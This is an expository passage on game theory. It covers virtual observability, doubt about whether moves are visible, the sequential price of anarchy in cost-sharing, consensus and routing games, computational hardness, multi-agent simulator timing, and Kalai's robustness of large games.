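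Refinements that require a sensible choice at every information set reject the better equilibrium. In that equilibrium, player 2 plans to go across, but if he had to move while player 3 was choosing left, he would go down and get 4. Tsakas and Sadanand, one of the originators of manipulated Nash equilibrium, think this requirement is too strong because player 2's plan threatens nobody.

Virtual observability selects the better equilibrium when player 3 moves last. If he could see who had gone down, he would choose left after player 1 and right after player 2. Player 2 would therefore go across, and player 1 would go down to get 3 instead of 1. If player 3 instead chooses first, in secret, the equilibria stay the same but the prediction falls to 1 each. If the others could see him choose left, player 1 would go across and player 2 down, and player 3 would get 0. If they could see him choose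 right, both would go across and he would get 1, so he chooses right.

### A conversation that never takes place

Virtual observability describes how people tend to think, but it does not explain why a rational player should think that way. *Beyond Normal Form Invariance* (Hammond, 2007) offers a reason based on cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs and bind nobody.

Suppose Ann could send Ben one message after making her choice and before he makes his. Three messages would be consistent with equilibrium play: that she has gone to the concert, that she has gone to the football, or that she chose at random and went to the concert with probability 2/3. If Ben believed each message and replied with his part of the same equilibrium, her payoffs would be 4, 2 and 4/3, so she would send the first. If Ben heard anything else, he would wonder whether she had made a mistake.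 Both of them can work out in advance that she would send the first message, so she doesn't need to send it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that Ben will listen to Ann. Hammond proves that every equilibrium of the game without messages is still possible when the first mover can send one, because the second mover may ignore it. To get Ann's favourite equilibrium, he has to assume that Ben follows any suggestion that would itself be an equilibrium. It is reasonable for Ben to do so when Ann has already chosen and wants to meet, but this does not follow from rationality alone.

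Hammond's theory selects the first mover's favourite equilibrium when she has exactly one favourite, and this can differ from the result of virtual observability. In his example, a third party puts up $4 for a round of matching pennies, and each player can also choose "edge". If both choose edge they get $1 each, and if only one does, neither gets anything. When the second player can see the first move, choosing heads or tails leaves the first player with nothing, so she chooses edge and he does the same. Both choosing edge is also an equilibrium when the first move is hidden, so virtual observability selects it. Hammond's theory instead selects the equilibrium in which both players toss their coins, because each then expects $2.

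Weber and colleagues wanted to separate virtual observability from the simpler idea that players use the first mover's favourite equilibrium as a tie-breaker, so they studied "weak link" games, in which the lowest contribution determines how well the group does. All players have the same favourite equilibrium, so the order of moves can't serve as a tie-breaker between different players' favourites. They interpreted the small timing effects they found as support for virtual observability.

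### Dropping the last check

Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, drop the requirement that the predicted choices be an equilibrium of the real game. In their version, General Virtual Observability, the first mover wrongly believes that the second will see her move and make the best reply to it, and she chooses accordingly. The second mover can't see the move, but he predicts it correctly and makes his best reply.

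They illustrate the difference with a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which the second mover wants to copy the first but the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. The earlier prisoner's dilemma in which Ben likes to repay cooperation has this structure.

| | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann moves first and Ben can't see what she does. Under the original procedure, the players pretend that he can. He would copy her, so she would cooperate. But mutual cooperation fails the check, because if Ben is going to cooperate anyway, Ann gets 3 by defecting. The procedure therefore predicts that timing makes no difference and both defect.

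Under General Virtual Observability, Ann cooperates because she thinks Ben will copy her. Ben correctly expects this and cooperates too, since 3 is better than 2. Both do better than in the Nash equilibrium. If Ben moves first, the theory predicts defection, because he knows that Ann would defect even if she saw him cooperate.

The theory assumes that Ben understands Ann's mistake perfectly, while she has failed to grasp a rule of the game. She could also discover her mistake by defecting now and then, because Ben would go on cooperating for as long as he expected her to cooperate, and she would get 3 each time. The theory is therefore more plausible for people who play once than for people with long experience.

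| Game, with the first move hidden | Virtual observability with the check | General Virtual Observability |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes, Ann first | Both at the concert | Both at the concert |
| Duopoly | 40 and 40 | 60 and 30 |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma, Ann first | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Matching pennies, Ann first | Both randomise | Ann may do anything, and Ben makes his best reply |

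Matching pennies shows a gap in the general theory. If Ann thinks Ben will see her coin, she expects to lose whatever she does, so the theory gives her no reason to prefer heads or tails, or to randomise.

Capra and colleagues also apply the theory to the Traveler's Dilemma. Two travellers each claim an amount between 4 and 8, in steps of 0.5. Each gets the lower of the two claims, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 1 more and the higher claimant 1 less. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. A first mover who thinks the other will see her claim expects him to undercut it by 0.5, which leaves her with 1.5 less than she claimed. Claiming 8 would then get her 6.5, while claiming 4 would get her only 4. General Virtual Observability therefore predicts that the first mover claims 8 and the second 7.5, but in their experiment first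 movers claimed less than second movers.

### Doubt instead of bias

Penta and Zuazo-Garin reach Kreps's prediction without assuming that anyone makes this kind of mistake. Their players only doubt, at some level of belief, whether a move is visible. The main example is the battle of the sexes with a third meeting place, such as a museum that neither Ann nor Ben likes much.

| | Ben: concert | Ben: football | Ben: museum |
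|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: concert** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: football** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: museum** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If it is common knowledge that neither can see the other's choice, reasoning alone cannot rule out any of the three places. Ann can justify going to any of them by guessing that Ben will be there, and justify that guess by supposing that he has made a similar guess about her. Now suppose everyone knows that Ann moves first, but there may be doubt about whether Ben will see where she goes.

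The argument is then the same as for the café and the station. If it is common knowledge that Ben can see her, he will follow her, so she goes to the concert. If he can't see her but believes that she thinks they are in that situation, he expects her at the concert and goes there. If she believes that he thinks this way, she goes there too, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level of belief.

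After fifty such steps, Ann and Ben both know that her move is hidden, both know that the other knows this, and so on through dozens of further levels. The concert is still the only choice that either can justify. A single belief at a remote level is enough to produce this. Penta and Zuazo-Garin compare the process to an infection, which needs a starting point and a chain of best replies to spread it. The museum can't be a starting point because Ann wouldn't go there if Ben could see her. Football could be one only if Ann might be able to see Ben's move, which the order of moves rules out.

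Penta and Zuazo-Garin also show that how likely a player is to be seen matters when the players' beliefs about this are common knowledge. Suppose Ann thinks there is some chance that Ben will see her. If the chance is more than one half, she can justify only the concert. If it is more than a quarter but not more than one half, she can also justify the football. If it is a quarter or less, she can justify the museum as well, since she expects 1 there if she thinks Ben will choose it, and no more than 4 × 1/4 = 1 from the concert.

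An openly acknowledged one-in-ten chance of a leak therefore doesn't determine which outcome the players reach. The same is true when Ann and Ben choose between the café and the station. If she expects him to be at the station when he can't see her, she gets 1 by going there and 0.2 on average by going to the café. The players end up at the concert in the infection example because the chain of beliefs ends with someone who takes it for granted that the move is visible, rather than with two people who agree that it might be.

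### Three results and their conditions

Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that for almost all possible patterns of belief about visibility, each player has only one justifiable choice. "Almost all" here means that close to any pattern of beliefs there is another that leaves each player a single choice, and that this choice stays the same under any small enough further change to the beliefs. Two patterns count as close if they nearly agree at many levels of belief, starting from the lowest, even if they differ completely at higher levels. The theorem does not imply that real people are likely to hold such beliefs.

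Their three main results describe which choice remains, and each applies to almost all patterns of belief in this sense:

- If the outcome of visible play is the same whichever player goes first, both players choose their part of that outcome. This covers the café and the station, and also games of pure conflict that have an equilibrium without randomising.
- If both players prefer every equilibrium to every outcome that is not an equilibrium, and don't care which of the latter occurs, each player chooses an action from one of the two outcomes of visible play. In the museum example, that leaves the concert and the football. The players might still miss each other, because this result allows doubt in both directions.
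- If it is common knowledge that only player 1's move could be visible, and the outcome of visible play is also an equilibrium of the hidden game, both players choose their part of that outcome. It is player 1's favourite among the equilibria without randomising.

The last result provides a rational basis for Kreps's conjecture. Weber and colleagues' procedure checks the same condition on the outcome, so the two theories agree whenever it holds. They differ in how they describe the players' thinking. In Weber and colleagues' theory, players treat a hidden move as if it were visible, while in the other they doubt, at some level, that everyone takes it to be hidden.

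The first result is demanding in games of pure conflict. Penta and Zuazo-Garin adapt an example from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Ann can choose a safe option that never loses and wins at most one cent, or an option that wins $100 if Ben makes one particular choice and otherwise loses one or two cents. Luce and Raiffa argued that playing safe would be unreasonable if Ann thought there was any real chance of Ben making that choice. She can justify either option when it is common knowledge that moves are hidden, but only the safe one under almost any pattern of doubt about whether they are.

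An option that nobody would choose when moves are hidden can also change the prediction. In the next table, Ann would never choose "top" if she were sure that Ben couldn't see her choice, because some other row always gives her a higher payoff.

| | Ben: left | Ben: centre | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: middle** | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

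If Ann thought Ben would see her move, she would choose top, expecting him to answer with left. Ben does choose left if he expects top, but if Ann expects left, she chooses middle, and if Ben expects middle, he chooses centre. The chain ends at middle and centre, with payoffs of 2 for Ann and 4 for Ben. Without the top row, Ann would choose bottom if Ben could see her move, so a chain could also start from bottom and right, and the theory would no longer predict just one of the two equilibria. Having the top row, which she wouldn't use, may therefore lower Ann's payoff by 1.

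These results assume two players whose payoffs are common knowledge. Both must be rational, believe that the other is rational, believe that the other believes this, and so on. Each action must have a single best reply, and the player who goes first must not be indifferent between the results of any two actions. In the basic model, a player sees the other's move perfectly or not at all. Penta and Zuazo-Garin say that the method extends to partial visibility, though its predictions may then be weaker. They leave games with more than two players to future work, so the results don't directly apply to a crowd of independent actors.

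The assumption about payoffs matters most. In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz studied simultaneous games in which players were unsure about payoffs instead of whether moves were visible. If players can imagine, at some remote level, that any action might be the best one regardless of what others do, then any action can start an infection. In the museum example, no outcome can then be ruled out, not even meeting at the museum. Penta and Zuazo-Garin reply that such extreme doubt is often implausible. If the numbers in the table are sums of money and everyone knows that both players prefer more money to less, doubt about how strongly they prefer it does not change the predictions.

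### The reply from the standard view

A defender of the standard view can accept all these theorems, just as he can accept that a possible leak affects play. The theorems concern doubt about whether later players will see a move, which is doubt about information. If it is common knowledge that Ann's choice is hidden, all three meeting places remain possible.

Penta and Zuazo-Garin's own setting supports this reading. Their third result applies even if both players choose at the same moment, as long as they agree that only Ben might learn Ann's choice, for instance because Ann has committed herself to ignoring Ben's. Ann then gets her favourite equilibrium. If the two choose at different times but agree that no choice can leak, she has no such advantage.

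The other side can answer that this kind of agreement hardly ever exists, and that the standard prediction can fail if certainty is missing at one remote level. But Weinstein and Yildiz's result shows that common knowledge of payoffs is just as fragile. The advantage of moving first therefore depends on people being surer about each other's payoffs than about who can see what. This is plausible for two friends who know each other's tastes and whose phones might reveal their choices, but less so for strangers who submit sealed forms to a trusted clerk.

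It is also doubtful that Kreps's students worked through long chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs. Penta and Zuazo-Garin claim only that people may behave as if they had. Virtual observability is closer to what a student might think, but it has to assume, without explaining why, that people reason as if they could see earlier moves that are hidden from them.

Bias and doubt lead to different predictions in the weak prisoner's dilemma. Ann gains 1 by defecting if Ben can't see her move and 1 by cooperating if he can. If she has doubts about visibility but no bias, she therefore cooperates only if she thinks he is more likely than not to see her move. If she is sure that it is hidden, she defects, whatever she thinks Ben believes about her. General Virtual Observability predicts that she will cooperate even after she has been told plainly in the rules that he can't see her move.

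## The view that sequential models should be the default

Virtual observability applies to players who know the order of moves but can't see the moves themselves. A broader proposal from computer science is to assume, unless there is a reason not to, that players choose one after another and that each sees the earlier choices. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, give two reasons for preferring such models. First, real systems can rarely make everyone choose at the same moment. Second, simultaneous models allow some very bad equilibria that people could reach only through unnatural coordination, such as all choosing the same overpriced machine. Many of these equilibria disappear when players choose in sequence.

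The first reason is weak on its own, because choosing at different moments doesn't make a game fully sequential. Paes Leme and colleagues have in mind computer networks whose users choose in quick succession. If the choices come too quickly for anyone to observe them, the sequence is hidden, and the standard theory treats it as simultaneous play. The case therefore depends mainly on the second reason.

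### Measuring how bad equilibria can be

In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced a measure that later authors called the price of anarchy. It compares the worst equilibrium with the best result that a planner could impose. Let C(*A*) be the total cost to all players of outcome *A*, and let C(opt) be the lowest possible total cost. Then

price of anarchy = the largest value of C(*A*) / C(opt) over all Nash equilibria *A* of the simultaneous game.

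Paes Leme and colleagues proposed a version for sequential play:

sequential price of anarchy = the largest value of C(*A*) / C(opt) over all outcomes *A* of subgame-perfect equilibria of the sequential game.

A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as the best possible outcome, and a value of 3 means that it costs three times as much. If the outcomes are benefits instead of costs, the fraction is inverted. For a class of games, theorists take the highest value that any game in the class reaches or approaches, usually allowing for the worst order of play. Both figures describe worst cases, so a lower one doesn't show that a typical group of players would do better.

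### Ten users and two machines

The main example is a cost-sharing game in which each of *n* users must choose one of two machines. One machine costs *n* to run and the other costs slightly more than 1. The users of each machine split its cost equally. Suppose there are ten users and the machines cost 10 and 1.10.

If all ten users choose the expensive machine, each pays 1. A user who switched alone would pay 1.10, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The total cost is 10, when everyone could have shared the cheap machine for a total of 1.10. As the price of the cheap machine falls towards 1, the ratio of these totals approaches 10, or *n* for *n* users.

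If the users choose one at a time and see all earlier choices, backward induction removes this equilibrium:

1. The tenth user joins the cheap machine if anyone is already there. With one person on it she would pay 0.55, compared with 1.11 on the dear machine. She chooses the dear machine only if all nine earlier users did.
2. Suppose the first eight users have all chosen the dear machine. If the ninth does the same, the tenth will follow and he will pay 1. If he chooses the cheap machine, the tenth will join him there and he will pay 0.55, so he chooses the cheap one.
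3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier user. Once anyone has chosen the cheap machine, everyone after that person does too.
4. If the first user chooses the cheap machine, all the others follow and he pays 0.11. If he chooses the dear machine, the second user will start using the cheap one, the rest will join her, and he will pay the whole 10.

Everyone therefore uses the cheap machine. The bad equilibrium survives in simultaneous play because no user can show the others that he has left the expensive machine. It also survives when users choose in turn without seeing earlier choices, so a modeller can't use this argument if the users fill in sealed forms. If the users know the order, virtual observability also selects the cheap machine, but that result depends on the psychological assumption.

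The users in this example need almost no foresight, because even a first user who ignored the others would rather pay 1.10 than 10. Foresight matters more if each user can either run a private machine for 1 or join a shared machine that costs 4.50 in total. Short-sighted users who arrive one at a time all take private machines, at a total cost of 10. With backward induction they all share, and each pays 0.45. The first user has to accept a bill of 4.50, expecting at least four others to join. Paes Leme and colleagues use the same kind of case to distinguish their proposal from earlier models in which players arrive in sequence without thinking ahead.

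### Bounds for larger classes of games

Paes Leme and colleagues extend the result to any number of machines, including cases where some users can use only some of the machines. With *n* users, the price of anarchy in simultaneous play is *n*. In sequential play, if no user is ever indifferent between machines, there is only one subgame-perfect outcome, and it costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* times the optimum. This sum grows roughly like the logarithm of *n*, reaching about 5.2 for 100 users and 7.5 for 1,000.

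The proof starts with the machine that would cost the least per person if everyone who could use it did. No user can pay less on any other machine, so the last of these users to choose will join if the others have. The one before can predict this and will join too, and so on back to the first. The same argument is then repeated for the remaining users. The outcome doesn't depend on the order of play, and the users don't need to know the order, so it is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

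Sequential play doesn't always lead to the optimum. Suppose ten users can share a machine that costs 1.10, split equally among those who use it, or use private machines that cost them 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The user whose private machine costs 0.10 will never share, because her part would be 0.11 even if all ten shared. Without her, the lowest possible share is 0.122, so the user whose private machine costs 0.111 also stays out. This continues until everyone uses a private machine, at a total cost of 2.93 instead of 1.10.

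In a consensus game, each player chooses red or blue and is penalised for every person he is linked to who chooses the other colour. In simultaneous play, two close-knit groups with weak links between them can get stuck with one group all red and the other all blue, because nobody wants to switch alone. Full agreement carries no penalty, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. In sequential play, if every two players care at least slightly about agreeing, full agreement is the only result. Once the first player has chosen red, each later player knows that choosing red will lead to everyone agreeing, while choosing blue would leave him disagreeing with someone.

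A third case is scheduling. Two people each have a job that takes one hour on one machine and 100 hours on the other, and each job is fast on a different machine. Each person waits until their machine has finished every job assigned to it. If both jobs are on their slow machines, neither person gains by switching, because they would wait 101 hours instead of 100. This equilibrium gets worse without limit as the 100 is increased. If the two choose in sequence, each takes their own fast machine. The sequential price of anarchy is finite for any given numbers of jobs and machines.

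Other theorists had tried to rule out the bad equilibria by requiring that no group of players can gain by switching together. This gives the same logarithmic bound for cost sharing, but it assumes that players can cooperate, and some games have no such equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires only individual rationality, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists. Paes Leme and colleagues also give examples where their approach doesn't help. In cut games, where players gain by differing from the people they are linked to, the simultaneous figure is 2 and the sequential figure is no lower. They accept that players may know less than the model assumes, and that some games in a wider class have arbitrarily worse outcomes in sequential play.

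Backward induction can remove good equilibria as well as bad ones. In *Sequential Solutions in Machine Scheduling Games*, Giessler, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2016) studied games in which an authority chooses the order of play and can change it in response to earlier choices. With two machines, the authority can always produce the optimal schedule. With three, they found a case in which every order leads to a schedule about 1.5 times as long as the best one, although the best schedule is always an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They also disproved a conjecture that the sequential price of anarchy for two machines is 3 for any number of jobs, showing that it is at least 4 with five jobs. If ties are possible, it grows at least in proportion to the number of jobs.

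### When players are indifferent

The strongest results for sequential play assume that players are never indifferent between options. Backward induction does not determine what an indifferent player will do, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium that player may choose whichever of the tied options is worst for the others.

Groenland and Schäfer (2018), in *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead*, give a small consensus game in which this happens. Three players choose red or blue in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 3 is linked to both of the others, but more strongly to player 2, so he copies player 2. Player 2 is linked only to player 3, who will agree with her whatever she does, so she is indifferent between the colours. If she plans always to choose the opposite of player 1, players 2 and 3 end up with one colour and player 1 with the other, whatever player 1 chooses. Adding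 even a slight link between players 1 and 2 would restore full agreement.

In *Some Anomalies of Farsighted Strategic Behavior*, Bilò, Flammini, Monaco and colleagues (2015) proved that the sequential price of anarchy for consensus games is exactly 3 when ties are possible. This ratio uses players' gains from agreeing rather than their costs, because the lowest possible cost is zero and can't be a divisor. By the same measure, the price of anarchy for simultaneous play is at most 2, because in any equilibrium each player expects at least half of what he could gain from agreement.

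The effect on cost sharing is larger. Paes Leme and colleagues wrote that their logarithmic bound would hold even with ties, but Bilò and colleagues found cases where it fails, even when each user needs only one machine. In that setting, the sequential price of anarchy is at least (*n* + 1)/2, which is 50.5 for 100 users instead of 5.2. If users may need several machines, it is at least *n* + 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), or about 95.8 for 100 users, which is almost as bad as the simultaneous figure of 100.

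| Game with *n* players | Simultaneous play | Sequential play without ties | Sequential play with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing, one machine each | *n* | at most about log *n* | at least (*n* + 1)/2 |
| Consensus, measured by costs | unbounded | always optimal | unbounded |
| Consensus, measured by gains | at most 2 | always optimal | 3 |

A defender of the sequential model can reply that ties are rare, since a tiny random change in the costs removes them. This is reasonable if costs are measured precisely and players notice small differences. But identical machines at identical prices are common, and many players will ignore a difference of a few pence. Ties also make it harder for earlier players to predict the results of their choices. In the consensus game, player 1 has to guess what player 2 will do when she is indifferent. If all players break ties in the same way, for example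 by always preferring red, full agreement is again the only outcome.

### Routing and the power to punish

In a **routing game**, each traveller chooses a path through a network. A traveller's delay on each road is a fixed number for that road multiplied by the number of people using it. *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019) shows that when *n* travellers all have the same start and destination, the price of anarchy in simultaneous play is exactly (5*n* − 2)/(2*n* + 1). This is 8/5 for two travellers and stays below 5/2 for any number of travellers.

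With two travellers, sequential play is better, with a figure of 7/5. The network that produces this figure has two parallel roads from the start to a junction, A, with the numbers 1 and 2. From A, a traveller can reach the destination through B or C. The roads from A to B and from C to the destination both have the number 1, while those from A to C, from B to C and from B to the destination have the number 0. A direct road from the start to the destination has the number 4.

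The best outcome is for one traveller to go through B and the other through C, using different roads to A. Their costs are 2 and 3, for a total of 5. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first traveller goes to A, then B, then C, and then to the destination, which costs her 3. She has used both roads that the second traveller might want, so going through A would cost him 4. He takes the direct road, which also costs 4, and the total is 7.

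If the first traveller took the shorter route through B, the second would go through C and could share her road to A, and her cost would still be 3. But if he stayed on the direct road, the shorter route would cost her only 2, so the outcome where she takes the longer route and he takes the direct road isn't a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. She keeps to the longer route only because he would react if she switched. Correa and colleagues note that small changes to the numbers can make this the only subgame-perfect outcome while keeping the ratio close to 7/5.

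Jasper de Jong and Marc Uetz had already studied travellers who can have different starts and destinations. They found figures of 3/2 for two travellers and about 2.13 for three, compared with 2 and 5/2 in simultaneous play, and conjectured that the sequential figure would stay below 5/2 for any number of travellers. A later researcher found that it exceeds 5/2 with four or more. Correa and colleagues then proved that it has no upper limit as the number of travellers, *n*, increases, even when they all share a start and a destination, and that it grows at least in proportion to the square root of *n*. Their formula puts it at 5 or more for 10,000 travellers. It can't exceed *n*.

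The proof uses a master plan that everyone is supposed to follow and a punishment for anyone who doesn't. In a simplified version of one case, the journey has four stretches, each with many parallel roads, and a traveller may use several roads in the same stretch. Each road delays its users by a quarter for each person on it. If people spread out and each uses one road per stretch, almost everyone has a total delay of 1. Under the master plan, travellers go in pairs, and both members of a pair use the same two roads in every stretch. Each traveller therefore uses eight roads with a delay of 2/4 each, for a total of 4.

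If a traveller takes a shorter route, those who come later punish him. Each of them joins one of his roads until each stretch has a road of his that four people are using. That road costs him 1 in each stretch, so his total cost is at least 4 and he gains nothing. Each punisher's cost is 1 on the crowded road and a quarter on an otherwise empty road in each of the other three stretches, or 1.75 in total. If she doesn't punish him, the travellers after her break ties by choosing her roads, and her cost is at least 2. Punishing him is therefore in her own interest, which makes the threat credible.

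Longer journeys make the plan more wasteful. With 100 stretches instead of four, almost everyone pays 100 instead of 1, provided there are enough travellers. The plan works only if travellers can see each other's moves, because nobody can punish a departure from it that they haven't seen. In simultaneous play, a traveller could take fewer roads and pay less.

The construction depends on ties. A traveller does equally well by following the master plan or abandoning it, and the punishments rely on a particular way of breaking ties. The same game also has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that leads to the best possible outcome. Correa and colleagues concede that the plan may look unrealistic, and they don't know whether the figure would still be unbounded without ties when travellers share a start and destination. Even so, the result shows that sequential play does not always protect people from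 bad equilibria.

Groenland and Schäfer proved that, on one class of simple networks, subgame-perfect outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game if there are no ties. The total cost is then the same in both models, although the first traveller gets the lowest-cost route. Relatively little is known outside such cases. According to *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025), there has been much less work on the price of anarchy for refinements of Nash equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium itself.

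### How hard the sequential prediction is to compute

Backward induction is simple, but the game tree can be enormous. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that finding the subgame-perfect outcome is PSPACE-complete for scheduling games and for congestion games, the wider class that includes routing. The task is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. Computer scientists expect that no method can solve all such problems in a reasonable time. *Equilibrium Analysis of Customer Attraction Games* (2023) reports a similar hardness result for players who compete for customers.

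Their proof for scheduling needs many players, but Correa and colleagues showed that two are enough to make routing hard. In their network, each town has its own toll road. If the first traveller leaves any toll road unused, the second will take it and share an expensive road with her at the start. She can keep him away only by using every toll road, and the cheapest way to do that is to visit each town exactly once, if such a route exists. Deciding whether one exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. By contrast, a computer can quickly find a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous version.

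Groenland and Schäfer point out that it's hard to believe ordinary travellers routinely solve a problem that is too hard for computers. They add that players often don't know who will come after them, what those people can do or what they want. It is also unclear whether long chains of backward induction are credible in large groups.

These results concern the worst cases, but real games may be easier. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that programmers have long found good moves in chess without searching the whole tree. In their cost-sharing game, a simple procedure finds the equilibrium, and the users don't need to know the order of play. Some refinements of Nash equilibrium in simultaneous games are also PSPACE-complete, so choosing a simultaneous model doesn't always avoid the problem. Given the hardness results, a modeller who relies on the sequential prediction needs a reason to think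 that the players can find the equilibrium in the particular game, and their being rational isn't enough.

Groenland and Schäfer show that players who look only a few moves ahead may do worse than players who don't look ahead at all, so limited lookahead doesn't always come close to the full solution. In a game based on one of theirs, ten users choose in turn between two machines. The first costs 10, shared equally. The second costs 11 for someone using it alone, but 2 each for any larger number of users. Users who don't look ahead all choose the first machine and pay 1 each. If each user considers only her own move and the next one, the first user expects to pay 5 on the first machine and 2 on the second. She chooses the second, the others follow, and everyone pays 2. Users who look ahead to the end of the game all choose the first machine.

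### Simultaneous actions in computer simulations

Researchers who train several AI agents together have a version of this dispute. Their simulators often collect an action from every agent and then treat the actions as simultaneous. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in their paper on *PettingZoo*, a software library for such training, object that the code nearly always carries out the actions one at a time. If two agents try to enter the same square, the one listed first may get it, and the other has acted on outdated information. In one popular simulation, agents fire beams to clean a river, and a beam stops at the first dirty tile. An agent that fires second can reach further because the first has already cleaned the nearer tile, so swapping the agents' labels changes the result. This bug went unnoticed for years. Terry and colleagues recommend that agents act in turn and receive a new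 observation each time. But they also prove that a sequential program can reproduce any simultaneous game by storing each action, unseen by the other agents, until all have chosen. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020) compares this to a card game in which players pick their cards one by one and reveal them together. In game theory, this is a sequential game with hidden moves. The programming argument therefore shows that the rules must specify how to settle conflicting actions, but not that the agents should see each other's moves. PettingZoo also offers an interface for simultaneous actions, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) still runs one of the library's tasks by submitting all the agents' actions before each step.

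## The view that order stops mattering when there are many small players

All the arguments so far depend on who moves when and who can see what, which a modeller often doesn't know. In *Structural Robustness of Large Games* (2006), the game theorist Ehud Kalai imagines a game whose only instruction is to visit a website before the end of the week and click on a choice. Some players may click early, some may ask their friends first, and the site may show how many people have chosen each option or let players change their minds. In *Large Robust Games* (2004), Kalai proved that, under certain conditions, if there are enough players and each is small, every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game remains approximately an equilibrium whatever the order of moves and whatever players learn about each other's choices.

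### Versions of the same game

Kalai starts with a simultaneous game in which players have private information. Each player learns his own type, a fact about himself such as which computer he likes, and knows only how likely the other players are to be of each type. A draft of the paper, Kalai's *Large Robust Games* (2002), defines an extensive version of this game as any finite tree that meets four requirements:

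- Chance gives the players their types, with the same probabilities as in the simultaneous game, and each player knows his own.
- Every player gets to choose an action at least once.
- If a player chooses more than once, only the last choice counts.
- The final choices lead to the same payoffs as they would in the simultaneous game.

Everything else can vary, as long as players remember what they knew and did. The order of play can be fixed, be random or depend on what has happened so far. Players may see all, some or none of the earlier choices. They may revise their own choices, make announcements, show selected opponents a binding commitment, or commit to not looking.

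A player carries a strategy over from the simultaneous game by making his first choice with the same probabilities and then sticking to it, whatever he sees. An equilibrium is extensively robust if these strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every extensive version. Many equilibria of small games fail this test, so Kalai uses an approximate version. An equilibrium is (ε, ρ) robust if, in every extensive version, the probability that some player ever reaches a point where he could gain more than ε by changing his plans is at most ρ. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and ε is a gain too small to matter.

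### Choosing a computer

Kalai's main example has *n* players who each choose computer I or computer M. Each player is equally likely to prefer either one, independently of the others. A player gets 0.1 for choosing her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of the other players who match her choice.

Everyone choosing I is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing M. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses her favourite computer. She then expects half of the others to choose each computer, so her expected payoff is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 from her favourite and 0.45 from the other one.

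Suppose a player who likes M learns that a share *x* of the others chose I. She gets 0.1 + 0.9(1 − *x*) if she keeps M and 0.9*x* if she switches. Switching is better only if 1.8*x* is greater than 1, so *x* has to be more than 5/9.

With two players, the share *x* is either 0 or 1, and half the time the other player has the other computer. As the group grows, a share above 5/9 becomes rare because the players' tastes are independent, like coin tosses.

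| Players | Others who must have the rival computer for a switch to pay | Chance that a given player would gain by switching | Chance that at least one player would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 56 of 99 | 11% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 556 of 999 | 0.02% | 0.045% |

With 100 players, regret is still fairly common but usually slight. A player who finds that 56 of the 99 others have the rival computer would gain only 0.018 by switching. The chance that anyone could gain more than 0.1 is about 3.5 per cent with 100 players and about two in a trillion with 1,000.

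The players might instead buy one at a time, with each seeing all earlier purchases. If later buyers will choose their favourites regardless, a buyer expects them to split evenly, so she should switch from her own favourite only if the other computer already leads by more than (*n* − 1)/9 purchases. With two players, a lead of one is enough, so the second buyer should copy the first. With 100 players, the lead must be at least 12, which no buyer before the thirteenth can see. One of the computers gets that far ahead at some point in about 45 per cent of cases, but a buyer who then switched would gain less than 0.01. With 1,000 players, the lead must be at least 112, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

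### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers families of simultaneous games with a limited number of types and actions. A player's payoff must depend only on his own type and action and on the proportion of other players with each type and action. A small change in these proportions must have only a small effect on payoffs, with the same bound for all games in the family. The players' types must be independent of each other. Players may differ in their payoffs and in how likely they are to be of each type.

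Then for any ε greater than 0, there are constants *A* and *B*, with *B* less than 1, such that

every equilibrium of every game in the family with *m* or more players is (ε, *A* × *B*^*m*) robust.

For any fixed ε, the chance that someone could gain more than that by deviating therefore falls exponentially as the number of players increases.

The proof relies on the ex-post test, which is whether anyone would change their action after seeing everyone else's type and action. An equilibrium approximately passes if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, nobody could gain more than ε by changing their action.

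**Large games pass the ex-post test.** *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* (Kalai, 2001) uses the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. If *n* people choose independently between two options, the chance that the actual share choosing one of them differs from the expected share by more than δ is at most 2e^(−2δ²*n*). In the computer game, the share has to be off by more than 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18 for anyone to want to switch. With 99 others, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The bound is 0.4 per cent with 999 others and less than one in 10^26 with 9,999.

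The actual proportions of players choosing each action are therefore very likely to be close to the expected ones. Since payoffs change smoothly with these proportions, the advantage of one action over another is nearly the same in all the likely outcomes. So the action that is best on average is also nearly best in each of them.

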